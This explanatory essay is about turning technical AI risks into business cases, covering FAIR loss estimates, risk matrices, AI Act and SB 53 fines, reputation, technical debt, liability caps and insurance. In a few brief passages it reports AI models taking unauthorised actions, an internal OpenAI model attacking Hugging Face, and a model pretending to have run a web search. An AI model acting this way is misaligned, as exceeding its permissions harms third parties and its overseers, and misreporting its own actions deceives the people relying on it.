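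The argument has another weakness when a warning does concern the most capable models. Being ahead helps safety largely because it gives a company time to stop and fix problems. If the company never stops because it might lose its lead, the lead makes it much less safe than it could.

Rivals may also slow down when others do. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might apply to every company.

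These pauses are weak evidence about longer ones. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, after pausing its largest planned reinforcement-learning run earlier that month. A company that stopped for a year might well lose its lead, and nobody has tried it. But an executive who fears this has a strong reason to want rules like the ones Pachocki describes, since a delay hurts a company much less if its rivals have to wait too. Some executives may oppose a particular rule because it is badly written. But one who opposes all such rules, and still cites careless rivals when an engineer asks for a delay, is probably more worried about losing customers than about the rivals' carelessness.

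## How is a technical risk turned into cost, compliance and reputation?

An engineer who asks for six weeks to fix a flaw is competing with colleagues who can say how much their projects will earn. To compete on the same terms, the engineer can make a business case that justifies the fix by its effect on revenue, costs, legal exposure or reputation. The arithmetic is easy, but well-supported numbers are hard to find, and the engineer will know only some of them.

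### From a flaw to a yearly loss

To put a price on a flaw such as "the agent has a credential problem", an engineer must first write a scenario, a short account of who does what to which system and who bears the loss. The engineer then estimates how many times a year the scenario is likely to happen and what it would cost each time, and multiplies the two to get the expected loss per year. Most flaws allow several scenarios, so the engineer does this for each one and adds up the results.

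Some security teams use a method called FAIR for this. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and splits each into smaller parts that are easier to estimate.

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI agent that pays its clients' invoices. The agent logs in with a credential that never expires and gives access to every client's account, so anyone who steals it can read bank details or send money. The engineers want six weeks to replace the credential.

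One scenario is a major breach, in which criminals copy the payment records of most clients. In FAIR, the frequency of breaches is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the share that succeed, which is called susceptibility. If the security team expects two serious attempts a year and the engineer thinks 2% of attempts would succeed, the frequency is 0.04 breaches a year, or roughly a 4% chance of a breach in the next twelve months. If the security team couldn't estimate the number of attempts directly, it could go a level deeper and estimate how often criminals come across the agent and how likely they are to act when they do. The FAIR Institute says analysts can stop at whichever level suits their data and time.

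FAIR also splits the size of the loss into primary and secondary losses. Primary losses come directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it and replacing the stolen credential. Secondary losses come from how customers, regulators, investors and others react, and are less certain but often larger. If a major breach would cause a primary loss of $3 million and has an 80% chance of a reaction that costs another $15 million, its average cost is $3 million plus 80% of $15 million, or $15 million.

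The FAIR Institute also lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. An engineer will probably think of the first three unprompted, so the list is most useful as a reminder to ask the lawyers and the sales department about the others.

Splitting the problem up helps mainly because nobody has to know everything. The engineer knows how easily an attack would succeed, the security team knows how often attacks come, and the finance and legal departments know what a successful one would cost. The split also shows which part a fix would change. A better credential might cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, but it wouldn't reduce the number of attempts or the cost of a successful breach.

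The company in the example ends up with three scenarios. In the worst one, thieves use the agent to empty many clients' accounts at once, and some of those clients go out of business.

| Scenario | Expected events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small leak | 0.30 | $0.4m | $0.12m |
| Major breach | 0.04 | $15m | $0.60m |
| Serious harm to third parties | 0.002 | $2bn | $4.00m |
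| Total | | | $4.72m |

These figures look more precise than they are, so FAIR analysts prefer ranges. The team might believe that the yearly chance of a major breach is between 1% and 10% and that it would cost between $5 million and $40 million. The expected loss from that row could then be anywhere from $50,000 to $4 million. Both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so analysts often have a computer pick values from each range thousands of times and count how often the loss exceeds a given amount.

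FAIR was developed for information security, but it isn't limited to human attackers. The FAIR Institute's definition of a "threat agent" includes technology, and the harm can be accidental, so the method would also cover an AI agent that pays a fake invoice without anyone having stolen anything. The Open Group's *O-RT Standard*, another version of the method, says that it applies to any risk scenario. The arithmetic does, but security teams have far fewer records of misbehaving agents than of stolen credentials. Analysts using FAIR can enter expert guesses as readily as data, and the total looks the same either way.

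It can also be unclear who would pay for a loss. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes it as unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. An engineer estimating the cost of a failure by the payment agent would have the same difficulty. If the agent sends $400,000 to a thief, the loss could fall on the client, the company that sold the agent or the developer of its underlying model.

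### What $4.72 million tells an executive

The table at first seems to favor shipping, because a six-week delay at $3 million a week costs $18 million, nearly four times the expected loss for a year. An engineer who did the calculation to argue for a delay may find that it weakens the case.

But the company pays for the delay once, whereas the expected loss from the flaw recurs every year until somebody fixes it. After about three years and ten months, the expected losses add up to more than $18 million. The executive therefore needs to know how long the old credential would stay in use if the company shipped now. Shipping now looks much better if the engineers have a firm date for replacing it three months after launch than if they put the repair on a list for later.

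The $18 million is also uncertain. Suppose the finance department finds that two-thirds of the expected customers would start six weeks later and stay just as long. The company would then lose $6 million of revenue, and the rest would only arrive late. If half of that $6 million would have been spent on computing and customer support, the lost profit is $3 million, which is less than the expected loss from a single year with the flaw. The $18 million could also be too low, because a rival might use those six weeks to sign up a client who would otherwise have stayed for five years. Executives tend to question an engineer's 4% much harder than a sales forecast, though both are guesses about the future.

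The company could also approve less than six weeks of work. Suppose the engineers could spend one week adding a limit on the agent's daily payouts, which would make the worst scenario 90% less likely. The week costs $3 million at the full rate and saves $3.6 million a year. The limit wouldn't make the small leak any less likely, but that leak accounts for less than 3% of the total. An engineer who began with "there is a 30% chance of a leak this year" would be drawing the executive's attention to the row that matters least.

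The savings in a business case should include only the losses that the fix would prevent. If a new credential stopped nine in ten of these events, it would save about $4.25 million a year and leave the rest as residual risk.

Executives can also mistake an expected loss for a forecast. In about two years out of three, none of the three scenarios would happen and the company would lose nothing. In most other years it would lose $0.4 million. It would never lose exactly the expected loss of $4.72 million in a year, so an executive who set aside that sum would seem too cautious almost every time. The FAIR Institute notes that giving the chance of losing more than a certain amount can be more useful. Here the engineer could say that the company has about a 4% chance of losing $15 million or more this year.

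About 85% of the total comes from the last row, and its probability of 0.002 is a guess that nobody can check against experience. Without that row, the expected loss is $0.72 million a year and the six-week delay would take 25 years to pay for itself. So the executive is deciding how seriously to take a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster. The engineer should say openly that the total depends on this guess, because a finance director will notice within minutes and may then distrust the other rows.

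### Why red, amber and green can mislead

Companies often use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A committee places each risk in a square, and the square's colour, usually green, amber or red, shows how urgent the risk is.

Suppose the company with the payment agent calls a risk unlikely if its chance of happening is below 5% a year, and likely if it is above 25%. It calls losses below $1 million minor and losses above $20 million severe. On its risk grid, unlikely but severe risks and likely but minor risks are both amber. Unlikely risks with a medium loss are green.

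| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small leak | High | Low | Amber | $0.12m |
| Major breach | Low | Medium | Green | $0.60m |
| Serious harm to third parties | Low | High | Amber | $4.00m |

The grid ranks the small leak above the major breach, although the breach has five times the expected loss. It also gives the small leak and the worst scenario the same colour, although the worst scenario is 33 times as costly. Moving the boundary for "unlikely" from 5% to 3% would turn the breach amber too, making all three look equally urgent.

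Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such mistakes are built into the format. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The payment agent's three scenarios follow that pattern, as do many of the risks AI engineers raise.

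Cox also found that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because both the inputs and the colours need interpretation. The security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, had the same complaint about these grids, also called heat maps. According to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*, the team asked what "red" or "high" meant, suspected that people often hadn't defined what they were rating, and turned to FAIR instead. Colours are also easy to manipulate. A manager who knows that an amber risk leads to a committee hearing has a reason to call a 6% chance 4%, and few colleagues would feel able to object.

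Talbot (2018), a practitioner who accepts many of these criticisms, argues that risk matrices get quick results, keep a workshop on track and start a discussion that can be worth more than the rating. This is a fair argument for using them to do a first sorting of fifty concerns in an afternoon. It is weaker when the committee is deciding whether to delay a product, because by then the colour is often the only record of the discussion.

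*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends that companies replace matrices with ranges and probability distributions. That may be more than a small team can manage, and it isn't certain to help. Cox noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, but the FAIR Institute's standard doesn't report a test of FAIR either. The main reason to multiply is that others can see the numbers and argue with them. A finance director who thinks $15 million is too high can explain why, but it is much harder to argue usefully about whether a risk is amber.

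A company that wants to keep its colour ratings could at least define each colour by a range of expected annual loss. If amber meant $0.5 million to $5 million, the small leak would be green and the other two scenarios amber, which ranks them better than before.

### What the fines add up to

Fines look like the easiest part of a business case because the law states the maximum. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the general scale for the European Union's AI Act. A company that uses AI in a way the Act bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

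A separate article, *Article 101*, covers developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million if they break the rules intentionally or negligently.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. The same law banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

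California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to large developers of frontier models. A developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements or breaking its own published safety framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

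Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, cited in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Type of violation | Maximum penalty | Rules apply from | Maximum for Anthropic, based on 2025 revenue |
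| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: banned uses of AI | €35m or 7% of revenue | February 2025 (newest bans December 2026) | About $320m |
| EU: general-purpose models | €15m or 3% of revenue | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | About $140m |
| EU: high-risk systems | €15m or 3% of revenue | December 2027 or August 2028 | About $140m |
| California: SB 53 | $1m per violation | January 2026 | $1m per violation |

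At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the original $10 million maximum would have equaled less than an hour and a half of revenue. The 3% fine would equal about 18 hours of revenue, but only because its ceiling is based on an earlier year's revenue and the company has grown so fast since. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and the third quarter's $17 billion brought the total to $33.3 billion by the end of September. A 3% fine in 2027 could therefore exceed $1 billion. For a company that isn't growing, 3% is about eleven days of revenue and 7% is about twenty-six.

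A business case that treats the maximum fine as the likely one overstates the risk. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and according to WSGR Data Advisor, it is hard to predict how the office will use its formal powers. The expected fine is the chance that the flaw breaks a rule, times the chance that the authorities find out and act, times the likely amount. If those were 50%, 10% and $20 million, the expected fine would be $1 million, and an engineer who had quoted $140 million would lose credibility.

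Losing European sales could cost a developer more than a fine. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. At the third-quarter rate, a month without European sales would cost about $1.1 billion, eight times the maximum 3% fine on 2025 revenue. If a developer ignores the AI Office's orders about a product built on its own model, the office can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The office must also publish its decisions and name the company, so even a small fine can help rivals win customers.

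An engineer's warning can affect the size of a fine. Authorities must consider, among other things, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the harm, and whether it reported the problem itself. A dated memo to an executive describing the flaw makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance. Careful executives may therefore take a written warning more seriously than a conversation, but others may tell engineers to stop putting such warnings in writing.

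SB 53 gives engineers a more specific argument. Since a developer can violate the law by breaking its own framework, an engineer can point to a sentence in that document and ask whether the planned launch would comply with it. The legal department will usually want to answer, even though the penalty is tiny. The argument only works if the framework commits the developer to something definite, and many frameworks are vague.

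Some serious dangers don't break any rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model that had never been on the market. An engineer who had argued for better monitoring of that model's tests purely on compliance grounds would have had a weak case in Europe.

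Postponed deadlines also weaken the compliance argument. If an engineer reports that a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly and mentions only the AI Act, the executive can answer that the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Even then, they won't cover a tool already on the market unless the company changes its design significantly. Older laws may matter more in the meantime. Franzen reports that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. The demand shows that regulators aren't waiting for laws written specially for AI, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic did anything wrong. For the agent with access to payments, the first things to check are probably ordinary data-protection law and the contracts with clients.

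### What a damaged reputation costs

Engineers often warn that a failure would "damage the brand", and executives often acknowledge the warning without pursuing it. Economists estimate this kind of damage with a method called an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the expected change from the actual change when bad news came out. If the shares fell 3% on a day when they would have been expected to fall 1%, the estimated effect of the news is a 2% loss, or $1 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

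Event studies of data breaches have mostly found that share prices fall by an average of a few per cent or less in the days around the announcement, with large differences between companies. Many engineers would expect a larger fall. It is much harder to measure how long the damage lasts, because share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the breach. A typical share might move by about 2% a day for such reasons, which adds up to about 3.5% over three days and 32% over a year of trading. If researchers average 100 breaches, the random error shrinks to about 0.35% for the three days and 3.2% for the year. They could easily detect a 1% drop in the first few days, but they couldn't tell whether it was still there a year later. When someone in a meeting says that breached companies always recover within months, there is usually only weak evidence for or against the claim.

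There is less evidence of how investors react to AI incidents. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded when its models attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can measure the effect on its share price. Listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, sell so many other things that a faulty chatbot may hardly affect their value, and news about their AI products often arrives with news about their rivals' products. An engineer who uses data-breach figures instead is assuming that investors would react to a dangerous model as they do to stolen passwords.

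Share prices are a poor basis for a business case. Even at $1.5 trillion, the low end of the valuation Anthropic was reportedly seeking, a 1% fall would erase $15 billion. With a 4% chance of a breach, the expected loss would be $600 million, which would seem to justify almost any fix. But this calculation rests on the weak assumption that one breach would lower the price by 1%. It can also count the same losses twice. Shares fall because investors expect the company to pay fines and lose customers, so an engineer who has already listed those losses can't add the fall in the share price. The $15 billion loss would also fall on shareholders rather than the company itself. Those shareholders may include the executive listening to the argument, which probably makes the figure more persuasive than it should be.

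Counting customers is more useful. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each. At the third-quarter rate, losing one of them would cost about $850 million a quarter. They could also leave quickly. According to Franzen, 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from usage charges, and much of its revenue comes without any long-term commitment.

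An engineer at a smaller company can do the same sum with the sales department's help. Suppose the payment agent has 200 clients who each pay $100,000 a year, and the sales manager thinks that after a major breach 15% of them would leave and new sales would fall by half for three months. The company would lose $3 million a year from those clients, plus the revenue from the missing sales. Unlike a warning about "brand damage", the 15% is an estimate the manager can check, by looking at which contracts let a client leave after a security failure and which clients asked about security before they signed.

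A business case for safety has to weigh customers who value it against those who don't. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, which is roughly $2 billion for the first nine months if that share held. Stricter screening would turn away much of that business, so an honest case for it would have to include the lost sales.

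A company also has a reputation with its own staff. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel the company isn't living up to it. A company can estimate the cost of such departures from what it already spends on hiring. If ten engineers left over a decision to ship and each cost $500,000 to replace, that would add $5 million, more than a year's expected loss from the payment agent.

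### Rushed architecture as a debt

A system built too fast costs money even if nobody ever attacks it. The programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to a loan. A team borrows time by taking a shortcut, then pays interest because every later change takes longer. It repays the loan by rebuilding the code properly. Engineers now call this technical debt.

For example, fixing the access key that forty customer-service agents share would take two people three weeks, or six weeks of work in total. Suppose the shared key creates an extra week and a half of work every month, because the team has to retest all forty agents whenever the key changes and trace odd log entries by hand. Within four months, the repair would save as much work as it took. If the company adds another forty agents first, the repair might take twice as long.

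This is often the easiest business case for an engineer to make, because it doesn't require estimating probabilities or convincing the executive that a disaster will happen. The finance department already understands interest, and the evidence is in the team's own timesheets.

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that machine learning systems build up debt unusually fast, and that much of it doesn't show in the code. A model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one of them can change the results everywhere. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. An improvement that looks harmless can then break a product the maintainers have never heard of. The paper predates today's chatbots and AI agents, but the second problem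 also applies in a company where agents pass work to one another.

The debt metaphor misleads in some ways. Unlike a borrower, who knows how much is owed, at what rate and by when, a team with technical debt knows none of this for certain and may not even know that it has any. The team that creates the debt may also not be the one that has to deal with it. One team may win praise for launching the forty agents on time and move on to its next project, while another spends the following two years untangling the logs. Executives are used to thinking of debt as normal and often sensible, so they may be quite happy to accept a dangerous design that an engineer describes as "technical debt".

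The comparison to debt fits security and safety worst, because interest is a steady cost, while a weak key may cost nothing for two years and then several million dollars in a weekend. Suppose a shared key causes extra work that costs $90,000 a year in engineers' time. If there is also a 3% chance each year that someone steals the key and does $10 million of damage, the expected loss from theft is $300,000 a year. An engineer who talks only about technical debt would leave out more than three-quarters of the expected cost. The repair costs $30,000, so the savings in engineers' time are enough to justify it, but an executive who thinks that only slower work is at stake has little reason to hurry.

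## What does the business case leave out?

A business case covers what a failure would cost the company, which can be much less than what it would cost everyone. For the company whose AI agent pays its clients' invoices, the expected loss from a weak credential was $4.72 million a year. Most of that came from a 1-in-500 chance of a $2 billion disaster. But if the company is worth $300 million, its owners can lose at most that much, and other people would bear the remaining $1.7 billion.

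### A loss larger than the company

For the company, the worst scenario therefore has an expected cost of 0.002 × $300 million, or $0.6 million a year.

| Scenario | Expected yearly loss to everyone | Expected yearly loss to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small leak | $0.12m | $0.12m |
| Major breach | $0.60m | $0.60m |
| Serious harm to third parties | $4.00m | $0.60m |
| Total | $4.72m | $1.32m |

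The six-week delay costs $18 million. It would pay for itself in less than four years if the company counted everyone's losses, but would take almost fourteen if it counted only its own. The limit on daily payouts also looks worse when the company counts only its own losses. It costs $3 million and makes the disaster 90% less likely, which saves $3.6 million a year in total but only $0.54 million for the company.

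If a disaster has a yearly probability p and causes a loss L, the expected yearly loss to everyone is p × L. For a company worth W, the expected loss is p × min(L, W), where "min" means the smaller of the two. Once L exceeds W, a worse disaster doesn't increase the company's expected loss, so for a company worth $300 million, a $20 billion disaster counts the same as an equally likely $300 million one.

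Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects people who might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can't lose more than $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. Similarly, the payment company could be wrong to sell the agent at all, as well as to sell it with a weak credential.

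The problem is smaller when a company is liable only for negligence. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.5 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster, which saves society $2 million a year. The company should buy it. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the safeguard saves the company only $0.3 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The safeguard then saves the company the full $0.6 million a year it would otherwise expect to pay, so the company buys it. But this works only if the company can tell what a court will accept as proper care, which is hard to know for a product as new as an AI agent.

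Victims might not receive the $300 million either. Much of a young software company's value comes from the future sales investors expect, and a disaster could wipe those out. If the company owned only $40 million in cash and equipment, its owners would lose $300 million, but the victims would share $40 million.

A company worth more than $1 trillion could pay for the disaster in this example, so the cap matters less for the largest developers. But it still matters for the most extreme risks. Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company's owners can't lose more than the whole company, so a business case treats human extinction and bankruptcy as the same financial loss to them.

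### A probability nobody can measure

Risk managers use the term "tail risk" for a very large loss with a small and poorly known probability. The 1-in-500 chance in the example is a guess, and a sensible engineer could just as easily have guessed 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Total expected loss to everyone | Total expected loss to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5,000 | $1.12m | $0.78m |
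| 1 in 500 | $4.72m | $1.32m |
| 1 in 50 | $40.72m | $6.72m |

Suppose the company will replace the credential in a year if it ships now. If we count everyone's losses, the $18 million delay is well worth the money at a probability of 1 in 50 but not at 1 in 500. The break-even point is about 1 in 116, and no test can show whether the true probability is above or below it. If we count only the company's losses, shipping looks better at all three probabilities, so an executive who counts this way can decide without settling which probability is right.

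A run of good years wouldn't settle how high the risk is, just as 24 successful shuttle flights couldn't settle the argument at NASA. If the risk is 1 in 50 a year, the company still has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. Pooling records from many companies helps more, but only if they run similar agents. If 100 such companies all got through a year safely, 1 in 50 would start to look too high, because at that rate they had only a 13% chance of doing so.

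An executive who uses the middle figure because they don't know which to believe will understate the risk. If all three are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 135 and the expected loss to everyone is $15.5 million a year, more than three times the loss at the middle figure of 1 in 500. Leaving the disaster out because nobody can measure it understates the risk even more, since this treats its probability as zero.

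But finance directors have good reason to distrust such calculations. An engineer can justify almost any expense by imagining a big enough disaster. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 trillion has an expected cost of $200 million, and nobody can prove that the chance is really 1 in a million.

It's more honest to give the range and the chance at which the decision changes. Judging whether the chance is above 1 in 116 is easier than estimating it exactly. The engineer can also look for a cheaper fix, such as the payout limit. When everyone's losses are counted, the limit pays for itself within a year if the chance is above 1 in 600, so people who disagree about the delay might still agree on the limit.

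### Outsiders, later years and things without a price

A company may not pay for all the harm it causes, even when it has the money. Software contracts often limit what the supplier owes a client, for example to one year's fees. If the payment agent's 200 clients each pay $100,000 a year, such a clause would limit their combined claims to $20 million. If one of those clients is a bakery that closes because it can't pay its suppliers, its staff would probably find it hard to sue, since they have no contract with the payment company. Their lost wages are part of the $2 billion, but the company may never have to pay for them.

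Contracts can also shift other parties' losses onto the company. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Where such a promise applies, an engineer can count harm to the other party as a cost to the company.

The business case also tends to leave out late harms. If a company plans three years ahead, a $100 million loss in year six isn't in the plan. A longer plan may still count the loss for less, because finance departments usually discount future money. At 15% a year, a $100 million loss in ten years counts as about $25 million today. Discounting makes sense for money, which the company could invest in the meantime, but a patient injured by a wrong dose in ten years will be hurt just as badly as one injured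 tomorrow. Some AI harms could take this long. For example, someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can find a dangerous use for them years later.

Other harms, such as fear, lost privacy and death, have no market price. An analyst can leave them out, which counts them as zero, or assign them a price and face objections.

The most famous case of choosing a price involves the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap safety improvements because making them sooner wasn't profitable, according to a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the arithmetic from a Ford memo. An $11 change to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. The change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100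 burned vehicles. Ford valued that benefit at $49.5 million in total, using $200,000 per death.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the federal road safety regulator and taken the $200,000 from the regulator's figures. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the notorious Pinto fires followed rear-end collisions. It also covered cars and light trucks in general, so it was not a calculation about whether to fix the Pinto.

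The memo wasn't really a business case either, because it counted every death at the regulator's price, whether or not the family would ever sue Ford. A business case would have counted only what Ford expected to pay, which could have been much less. The change failed at the regulator's price of $200,000 per death, but would have broken even at about $690,000. Because the memo stated the price, people could argue with it. A business case that counts only fines and lawsuits also puts a price on each death, without anyone having to write it down.

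### Could liability, insurance or better models close the gap?

Legal liability, insurance and better models partly address these gaps in the business case, but none had got very far by late 2026. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they do to others, insurance covers losses too large for them, and better models can estimate the probabilities.

Liability can be expensive when the victims can show what they lost. Sellers reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover. The settlement is about a third of the company's 2025 revenue, so an engineer who warned about copyright would have had a strong business case. It is less clear who would have to pay when an AI agent sends money to a thief, and in any case the courts can't collect more than a company has.

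Governments could require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell points out that this would exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate. The payment company might be willing to pay the $4 million a year that the disaster costs on average, but it could never set aside $2 billion. Making a parent company liable avoids this problem, provided the parent has enough assets to pay and can control what the subsidiary does.

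Insurance could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly cost. An insurer that covered the whole $2 billion would charge at least $4 million a year. If the company limited daily payouts, making the disaster 90% less likely, the insurer could cut the premium to about $0.4 million. The engineer could then show the executive a saving of $3.6 million a year.

The company has little reason to buy this policy, though. Without insurance it would lose at most $300 million, so 85% of the price would pay for losses it would never bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can easily check whether the agent has a payout limit, but would have more trouble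 checking whether anyone reads the agent's alerts overnight. If the price is the same whether or not anyone reads them, a fully insured company no longer has even its own $300 million at stake.

In July 2026, however, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes, and most clients hadn't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the other reports also describe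 a move towards exclusions.

Even willing insurers might not be able to cover the worst cases. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In September, Allen (2026) proposed four policies to help the United States build an AI insurance market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

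The exclusions do help an engineer who is worried about ordinary losses. Suppose an insurer had agreed to pay $10 million of the $15 million that a major breach would cost, and then added an AI exclusion. At a 4% annual chance of a breach, the company's expected loss would rise by $0.4 million a year, and its executives might not have noticed. An engineer could usefully ask the finance department whether the policy still covers such a breach.

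Quantitative risk modelling tries to improve the estimate of the disaster's probability by splitting the disaster into steps, as FAIR does with a breach. The company already estimates that thieves make two serious attempts a year and that 2% of attempts succeed. If 5% of successful thieves empty many accounts at once, the chance of the disaster is about 1 in 500 each year. Engineers can test some of these steps, for example by releasing a fake thief into a copy of the system and counting how many accounts it empties before anyone notices.

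But the errors multiply too. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 27. If the errors are independent, it would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven, which is only slightly better than the range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. OpenAI's forecast of how often a model would pretend to have run a web search was wrong by a factor of about 20. That error could be measured because the behaviour was common enough to count afterwards, but nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented disaster that way. A better model also wouldn't remove the cap, because the company would still multiply even an excellent estimate of p by $300 million.

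### A login flaw at Microsoft

Sometimes the business case is against fixing a flaw. In 2016, Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security engineer, was investigating a break-in at a large technology company. After months of research, he found a flaw in a Microsoft product. The product let people log in once and then use nearly all their work programs. An intruder who had already broken into a customer's own server could copy a secret key, forge login credentials and enter the customer's cloud accounts as almost anyone, leaving little trace. ProPublica published Harris's account in 2024.

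Harris first reported the flaw to the Microsoft team that decides which security problems need fixing. The team declined to act because an attacker would have to break into the customer's server first. It regarded that server as the "security boundary", a term it hadn't yet formally defined. Harris then went to the managers of the login product and proposed telling customers to turn off the single login as a temporary remedy. He says nobody agreed to fix the problem quickly, even though they all thought it was huge.

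Harris says a product manager objected mainly that announcing the flaw would alert attackers and that the remedy would hurt the business. The remedy would have stopped federal employees from using their smart cards to log in to cloud services, when Microsoft was hoping to win part of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The single login also gave Microsoft an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalls the manager telling him that it "was a business decision, not a technical one".

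Microsoft's calculations could have favoured waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remedy had a 5% chance of costing Microsoft $2 billion in profit, while leaving the flaw in place had a 20% chance of costing it $200 million. The expected cost would be $100 million for the remedy and $40 million for waiting. The result would be the same if an attack also cost customers $5 billion, because Microsoft's business case needn't include their losses.

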